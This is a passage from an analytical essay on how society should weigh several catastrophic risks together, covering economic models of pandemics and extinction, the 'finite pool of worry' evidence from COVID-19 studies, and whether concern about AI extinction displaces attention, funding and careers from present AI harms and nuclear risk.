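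On that basis, a pandemic that killed 5% of the population, roughly as bad as the 1918 flu, would be as harmful as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption if risk aversion is 2. For a pandemic about every 50 years that kills 4% of people on average, society would pay around 10% of consumption to remove the danger. About 40% of that amount is due to a background risk, that of severe recessions. If pandemics were twice as frequent and the risk of recessions were also more severe, society would pay about 18%. (These last figures assume risk aversion of 3.)

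Society's willingness to pay to avert several deadly catastrophes together still doesn't equal the sum of what it would pay to avert each one alone. But the formula from the 2015 paper no longer applies, because a deadly catastrophe leaves some people with normal consumption and others with none. To find the best policy, one has to calculate welfare separately for every combination of projects.

### Can the model be extended to extinction?

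With risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C, which falls without limit as consumption C approaches zero. If extinction is represented as zero consumption, society would therefore give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Martin and Pindyck avoid this result by assuming that extreme losses are rare enough. Their example with risk aversion of 4 is close to the point where this assumption fails. If the average loss from a climate catastrophe were about 22.5% instead of 20%, the expected loss of welfare would be infinite and the calculation would no longer work.

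The model in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) has a similar limit. With a single danger and risk aversion of 2, the total loss from a catastrophe that halves consumption and can recur is finite only if its annual probability is lower than the rate at which society discounts the future. At a discount rate of 2%, the loss is infinite if the catastrophe is expected every 40 years, but finite if it is expected every 60 years.

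Using the value of a statistical life keeps the loss finite, but it isn't reliable for disasters close to extinction. With risk aversion of 4, it implies that killing 80% of the population is no worse than cutting everyone's consumption by 62%, which few people would accept. The value comes from decisions about small risks, and Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay far more to avoid certain death. Applied to the whole American population, it gives a total of about $3,000 trillion, which is nearly four times the present value of 40 years of the country's output and more than any society could pay. Martin and Pindyck also don't try to settle how much it matters whether future people exist, which is central to how bad extinction would be.

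The most important difference is that people survive the catastrophes in the 2015 model. Here, a catastrophe is recoverable if humanity's future continues afterwards, even at a lower level, and terminal if it ends that future. Background risk raises the value of averting a recoverable catastrophe because survivors of the other catastrophes will be poorer and will have a greater need for what they have left. Terminal catastrophes leave no survivors, so the only remaining effect of background risk is that there is less to lose.

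If the two certain catastrophes in the first example would each kill everyone, averting only one would save nobody, but averting both would save humanity. When both are recoverable, society would pay 40% of consumption to avert the first and only a third of the remainder to avert the second. Averting one catastrophe therefore weakens the case for averting another if both are recoverable but strengthens it if both are terminal, as with the survival chances that multiply.

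Many of the dangers on Ord's list could cause either a recoverable catastrophe or extinction. He expects humanity to recover from most full-scale nuclear wars, so a high risk of severe but recoverable pandemics could make preventing those wars more valuable. A high risk of extinction from AI would make preventing them less valuable, because humanity might not last as long to suffer their effects. In the 2015 model, a constant risk of extinction acts like a higher discount rate. Ord's estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to that rate. With risk aversion of 2, this would lower society's willingness to pay to avert the severe pandemic in the table from 15.9% of consumption to 15.4%.

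A terminal risk also lowers the value of saving money. Martin and Pindyck mention the "dead anyway" effect, a term from earlier work on individuals. People who are likely to die soon will pay more for a given improvement in their chance of survival, because they may not live to spend the money. Something similar applies to a society. If AI has a 90% chance of destroying humanity this century, preventing an existential nuclear war is worth a tenth as much as it would be without that risk, but so is a dollar saved for the next century. Preventing nuclear war therefore becomes less attractive compared with helping people now, but not compared with saving for the distant future.

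### Does the effect matter at present levels of spending?

The Ensia article *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* argues that society would have to choose among policies against catastrophes if they used up all its resources, but that it seems nowhere near that point. The article recommends starting with an ordinary cost-benefit comparison for each danger.

American spending on pandemics supports this. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the United States in 2018 should have been willing to pay around $1 trillion a year to eliminate the danger, and at least $500 billion even if each life is valued much lower. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, was about $8 billion, or roughly 0.06% of American consumption. Several studies they cite found that much cheaper measures could greatly reduce the danger,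 though not eliminate it. In practice, the problem is that governments spend too little on good projects, not that they have approved too many.

But the effect may be large even when spending is low, because the ratio of benefit to cost that the next project must meet depends on the benefits of earlier ones. If a cheap programme eliminated the severe pandemic in the table, that ratio would have to be at least 1.19 with risk aversion of 2, and about three with risk aversion of 4. If the programme removed only a hundredth of the danger, which seems closer to what most existing programmes could achieve, the required ratio would rise by about 0.2% with risk aversion of 2 and about 2% with risk aversion of 4.

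Tsur and Zemel point out that governments can spread work on a danger over many years, so each year's decision is small even if the total effort is large. In their model, society chooses how much to spend as time passes instead of making a permanent commitment at the start. The 2015 result also depends on measuring costs and benefits as shares of consumption. If both instead changed consumption growth, the ordinary rule would apply, though Martin and Pindyck think this is a much less reasonable way to describe the costs.

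The effect would matter most for policies that cost several per cent of consumption. By one estimate, preventing nuclear terrorism by inspecting every shipping container entering the United States and improving intelligence could cost 3% of GDP. Delaying advanced AI for decades could cost much more if AI would otherwise have made people far richer. A society considering both policies should compare doing both, only one or neither, because paying for one would change whether it should pay for the other.

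## Does a new risk draw attention and money away from old ones?

Even a society that has the money to work on every danger has limited time to think about them. A new danger could therefore lead people to worry less about an old one, read and talk about it less, or give it less money and fewer years of work. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone can remain as afraid of nuclear war as ever while reading only about AI, and a foundation can keep funding arms-control research that has disappeared from the news.

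Most of the good evidence on worry and attention comes from COVID-19, which arrived suddenly and so allowed researchers to see what happened to older concerns, especially climate change. On balance, this evidence suggests that a new danger draws a lot of attention away from old ones but reduces worry about them little, if at all. There is much less evidence on money.

### The finite pool of worry

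According to the finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis, people who become more worried about one risk become less worried about others, as if they had a limited capacity for worry. The psychologist Elke Weber, who made the idea well known, argues in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that worry, more than calculation, moves people to protect themselves. If the pool is finite, a campaign that frightens people about climate change could leave them less prepared for something else. She therefore advised scientists and policymakers to decide which set of risks they want to keep in the public's mind.

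Her main evidence was an experiment with farmers in Argentina. The farmers made planting decisions in two scenarios, the second of which added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. In each scenario, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about the climate, politics, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The forecast made them more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although nothing in politics had changed. In both scenarios, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

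In *Lost in between crises*, Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) point out that the experiment had only 14 participants. In a group that small, a correlation of −0.5 is not clearly different from zero. They also mention American polls in which the share of people who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the world economy went into crisis. This drop fits the hypothesis, but politicians were also changing what they said about the climate during those years.

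Other psychologists instead expect worry about one risk to increase worry about others, an effect called affect generalisation. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who felt threatened by one danger tended to rate other dangers as more likely too. On this view, a frightening epidemic makes people more anxious in general, so they should also worry more about climate change.

### Worry and attention during COVID-19

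In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, used the COVID-19 pandemic to test Weber's hypothesis in the United States, Italy and China. They also tested a variant, the finite pool of attention, which holds that paying more attention to one threat leaves less for others. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

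Sisco, Constantino and colleagues used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, according to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier poster on the same research. About 15,000 of the responses came from residents of six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, and the other 5,000 came from a representative sample of Americans in April 2020.

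The statistical tables for the preprint, also called *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, show how answers in the six cities changed with the number of daily new cases. The figures below, converted from those results, show how many points answers moved on the survey's scales with a tenfold rise in daily cases. "None clear" means the change could easily be due to chance.

| Threat | Worry about it | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
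|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Losing a job | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Climate change | +0.02 | −0.02 | None clear |
| Terrorism | None clear | −0.05 | None clear |

The pandemic threatened people's jobs directly, so it is unsurprising that they worried and thought more about them. Climate change and terrorism had little to do with the pandemic, and people thought about them slightly less without becoming less worried. But the changes for climate were tiny, and the survey results alone would be weak evidence for a finite pool of attention. Media data provide further support. In weeks when people in the six cities tweeted more about COVID-19, they tweeted less about climate change and terrorism and more about the economy and unemployment, and news coverage followed the same pattern.

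People who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change. Some people worry about everything, which could explain this without either worry affecting the other. But when researchers followed the same people over time, those who became more worried about COVID-19 also became more worried about climate change, which is harder to explain by temperament.

The link was stronger for some worries than for others, though. In the American sample, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 points more worry about climate change, 0.17 about the economy, 0.07 about immigration and almost none about illegal immigration. These differences suggest that fear didn't simply make people more anxious about everything. People may link the pandemic with climate change because scientists warn about both, but Sisco and colleagues found that the similarity people saw between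 the two did not fully explain the connection.

### The British survey

A second study, *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. They also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

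The researchers asked which was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% named COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world as a whole, 33% named COVID-19 and 55% climate change. It is striking that so many people chose climate change during a lockdown, although a question about "the future" probably favours the slower danger.

In about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. The share containing "covid" was 1.5%, over twenty times as high.

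Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. If so, people could keep worrying about a familiar danger when a new one arrives, even if they would worry less about an unfamiliar one. But Evensen and colleagues also acknowledge that the period included youth climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a British commitment to net-zero emissions, any of which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. They also asked whether climate change is real and serious, which people can keep believing while worrying about it less.

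### How much attention moved

The number of tweets about climate change fell during the pandemic, as well as their share of all tweets. A fall in share alone could mean only that people added tweets about COVID-19 to everything else they wrote. According to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*, researchers at Stony Brook University in New York counted 8 million tweets about climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. Their paper, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, notes that Twitter had more daily users in the later years. It also reports fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths.

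The change on Facebook was larger. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate change material fell by 80% as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly during the record wildfires and droughts that autumn, then fell again. So people still noticed the old danger when it produced news of its own. This is little reassurance to people who work on nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because they hope to prevent the events that would produce such news.

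Some evidence, however, suggests that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) uses lists of emotional words to analyse nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. When COVID-19 surged, these tweets expressed less fear and anxiety, even after accounting for media coverage, natural disasters and major political events. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

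Surveys and tweets measure different things, so both results could be right. A survey question reminds people about climate change and asks how they feel about it, which may bring back a worry they hadn't thought about for weeks. People tweet what they feel like saying, without being asked. The mix of people tweeting about the climate also changes. If anxious people switched to writing about the virus while professional campaigners kept writing about the climate, the average climate tweet would become less fearful even if nobody's feelings about the climate had changed.

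The question is still open. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, an article on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* suggests that concern might also fall because people facing an acute threat may deliberately set a slower one aside for a while. They haven't run out of worry, and can presumably return to the older danger when the emergency ends.

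### From worry to action

What people do about an old danger matters more than how they feel about it. In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange ran two experiments to see whether thinking about COVID-19 made people less willing to help with other crises. In the first, 402 people in the UK read a text about either the pandemic or the history of doors, then had chances to act to help the environment or say that they intended to. The second measured help for refugees. Reading about the pandemic made people more anxious but did not change what they did or intended to do in either experiment.

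The first experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. However, everyone in it had lived with the pandemic for more than a year, so the people who read about doors were also well aware of it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a reminder of COVID-19, and the effect of the pandemic itself might have been larger.

Survey results on political support are similar. In the preprint's tables, people who worried more about COVID-19 were more likely to support climate policies in all three countries, and this link was strongest in the United States. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry.

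Weber describes a different limit on action, which she calls the single-action bias. People who worry about a danger often do one thing about it, feel better and stop, even if several measures together would protect them better. For example, radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their land or buy crop insurance, although farmers with stored grain may need insurance less. The bias concerns several measures against one danger, and none of these studies tested whether it also applies across dangers. If it does, someone who has given money to prevent an AI catastrophe might feel that they have done their part for humanity and ignore an appeal about nuclear war.

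### Does talk of extinction distract from AI's present harms?

In 2023, when many AI scientists and company heads began to warn publicly about extinction, critics objected that the warnings would distract from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination, disinformation and job losses. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the *Washington Post* reporting critics' complaint that people worried about AI were preoccupied with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

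A committee of Britain's House of Lords agreed in part. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, claimed that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing harms.

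Some critics extend the argument to other global dangers. In the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers wrote in 2023 that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. But the public statement they were objecting to called for extinction from AI to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, much as Rachel Carson had placed pollution next to nuclear war sixty years earlier. Its signatories can't control, however, whether readers then pay less attention to the other risks, so the disagreement has to be settled by evidence.

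*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings that AI threatens humanity draw attention away from its present harms. The experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

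Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
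|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously. If they had also distracted people from present harm, the figures in the other three rows should all be negative, but only one is. It shows a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harm, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in the third and largest experiment, whose published results imply that any fall in the ratings of present harm was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

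People were also more concerned about present harm than existential harm to begin with, and they thought AI was more capable of causing present harm and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about as high as that of present harms, which is odd because human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring system. A ten-point scale leaves little room to express the difference, as does the seven-point scale in the World Economic Forum's survey. Some people may also have struggled to imagine the impact of something they didn't believe would happen.

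### What five headlines cannot show

These experiments tested worry much more than attention. The control group read nothing, so participants who read about extinction did not have to give up an article about discrimination. On a newspaper's front page, however, every story takes the place of another. Readers might still say they are just as concerned about discrimination when a researcher asks, but hear about it less because editors prefer stories about extinction. The studies of COVID-19 found roughly this combination of steady concern and reduced coverage.

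The experiments also do not show how newspaper editors, legislators or foundations behave. A legislative committee has a fixed number of hearings and a foundation has a budget, so devoting more to one subject may leave less for another, however worried their members are. People rating statements on a screen face no such limit. Reading five headlines in a few minutes may also affect people differently from years of news coverage.

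The experiments also compared only dangers caused by AI. Learning that a technology might destroy humanity could easily make people more suspicious of it in general, and the first experiment found some sign of this. There is less reason to expect that learning this would make them more worried about nuclear missiles or pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important they considered other problems facing society, which comes closer to the question about older risks, but the main text of their article doesn't give the result.

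Government actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether concern about extreme AI risks displaces concern about present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most dangerous systems. At the international AI summit held in the UK a few days after the order was issued, three of the four discussions about risk concerned extreme dangers. The organisers said that other international meetings and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Two events can't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the executive order is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction stops governments from addressing anything else.

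Attention to AI may also come from subjects other than catastrophes, such as celebrity gossip or football. If older risks get only a small part of the public's attention, most of what a new risk takes will probably come from these other subjects. During the pandemic, the subjects that people connected with it even gained attention. News about AI in military command systems might do the same for nuclear war, though it might not help other aspects of nuclear policy, such as treaties.

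### Three explanations for a falling share

Funding is easier to measure than worry, but the totals are easy to misread. If funding for AI risk rises while nuclear work's share of all funding falls, there are at least three possible explanations. Donors may have moved money from nuclear work to AI. New donors may have arrived to fund AI, increasing the total. Or funding for nuclear work may have declined for unrelated reasons. The table illustrates each case with invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, starting from $50 million for nuclear work and nothing for AI.

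| Explanation | Nuclear work afterwards | AI work afterwards | Nuclear share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement: donors move $20 million to AI | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Growth: new donors bring $100 million for AI | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Unrelated decline: $20 million goes to other causes, and new donors fund AI | 30 | 100 | 23% |

A fall in nuclear work's share of funding is not evidence that AI displaced it, because nuclear work keeps its largest share in the only case where AI took money from it. The dollar amount is a better guide, but nuclear work ends up with $30 million whether AI displaced it or its funding fell for unrelated reasons. To tell these two cases apart, we need to know where the $20 million it lost went.

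The MacArthur Foundation was for many years among the largest private funders of work on nuclear dangers. In 2021 it announced that it would wind down its nuclear programme because it no longer saw a way to achieve the programme's main goal. The public alarm about AI in 2023 cannot have caused this decision, which came more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

The foundation was already funding some work on AI. In 2021 it gave $1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute and $200,000 over two years to AI for the People. But both groups focus on AI's present harms rather than extinction, and the grants were small next to a nuclear programme that had spent tens of millions of dollars. The fall in nuclear funding while AI funding rose could suggest that AI was the cause, but the two look unrelated here, though a foundation's published reasons may not be its only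 ones.

Foundation grants to critics of AI also provide a small test of Buolamwini's claim about money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings about extinction became front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year over the same period, and the MacArthur Foundation's support for AI for the People rose from $100,000 to $175,000.

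So these groups did not lose their funding when talk of extinction became common. The alarm may even have helped them by making AI in general seem more important. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 grants may reflect earlier decisions. We also can't tell from the grants whether the groups would have received more if the foundations' staff had never heard of extinction from AI.

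### How to detect displacement

The best evidence would come from following individual donors. If AI draws money away from older risks, donors who take up AI should cut their nuclear grants by more than similar donors who do not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first group cuts its nuclear funding by 40% and the second by 30%. Something other than AI probably explains the 30% cut, and AI might explain the first group's extra 10 percentage points. The comparison works only if the two groups were alike beforehand. A foundation that had already lost interest in nuclear policy might have cut its nuclear grants anyway, and taken up AI because it was looking for a new subject.

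Timing is also evidence: if nuclear funding was already falling at the same rate before anyone funded work on AI risk, AI funding did not start the decline. A foundation's internal documents could be even more informative, because staff often record which proposals they considered together and why they rejected some. A note that a nuclear project was rejected in favor of an AI project would be direct evidence of displacement, and several years of these records would show how common it is.

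Whether concern about AI has increased total funding for work on global catastrophes depends on what the new donors would otherwise have done with their money. Some people who made their money in technology might never have funded such work if AI had not interested them in the subject. In that case their donations add to the total, and if some of them later support work on pandemics or nuclear war too, interest in AI will have brought money to the older risks. If they would otherwise have funded nuclear work, interest in AI has diverted money from it. Records of past nuclear grants would not show that loss, so researchers would have to ask the donors what else they had considered funding.

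Philanthropy also accounts for only part of the work on these risks. Governments negotiate arms treaties, maintain nuclear forces and run most disease surveillance. A change in foundations' priorities can weaken the independent experts who advise and criticise governments, but it is weak evidence that diplomats or health officials have less time for their work.

### Careers and advice

Displacement is easiest to see inside a single organisation, because its staff have a fixed number of working hours. One example is 80,000 Hours, which in 2020 recommended that people work on seven problems, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Four were specific dangers (AI, biological catastrophes, nuclear war and extreme climate change), and three were broader (research into global priorities, building the effective altruism movement and improving how institutions make decisions).

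Aird suggested that if the estimates in Ord's table were roughly right, 80,000 Hours should perhaps put more emphasis on the three broad problems relative to nuclear security and climate change. Aird based this on Ord's high estimates for unforeseen and other human-made risks, not on AI. Nuclear work could therefore have lost some priority on 80,000 Hours' list even if nobody had become more worried about AI.

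In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well. This displaces other work within the organisation, because an adviser who spends an hour with someone interested in AI can't spend that hour with someone interested in arms control. The decision was good if the marginal return to the AI work is higher than the marginal return to the work it displaced.

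The effect on the number of people working on nuclear risk is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours advises only a small part of the workforce, and some of the people it steers into AI would otherwise have gone into software or finance rather than arms control. Specialists would give up much of their expertise by switching fields, so a new risk probably attracts students and people early in their careers first.

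Counting the experts who leave nuclear policy for AI would therefore miss much of any displacement. The first sign might be fewer good applicants for junior posts, while the number of senior experts stayed the same for years. It would help to ask people who recently started working on AI risk what they would have done otherwise. If there were 2,000 of them and one in twenty would have worked on nuclear weapons, nuclear policy would have lost 100 people. That would be a small share of the AI recruits but possibly a large loss for a field as small as nuclear policy.
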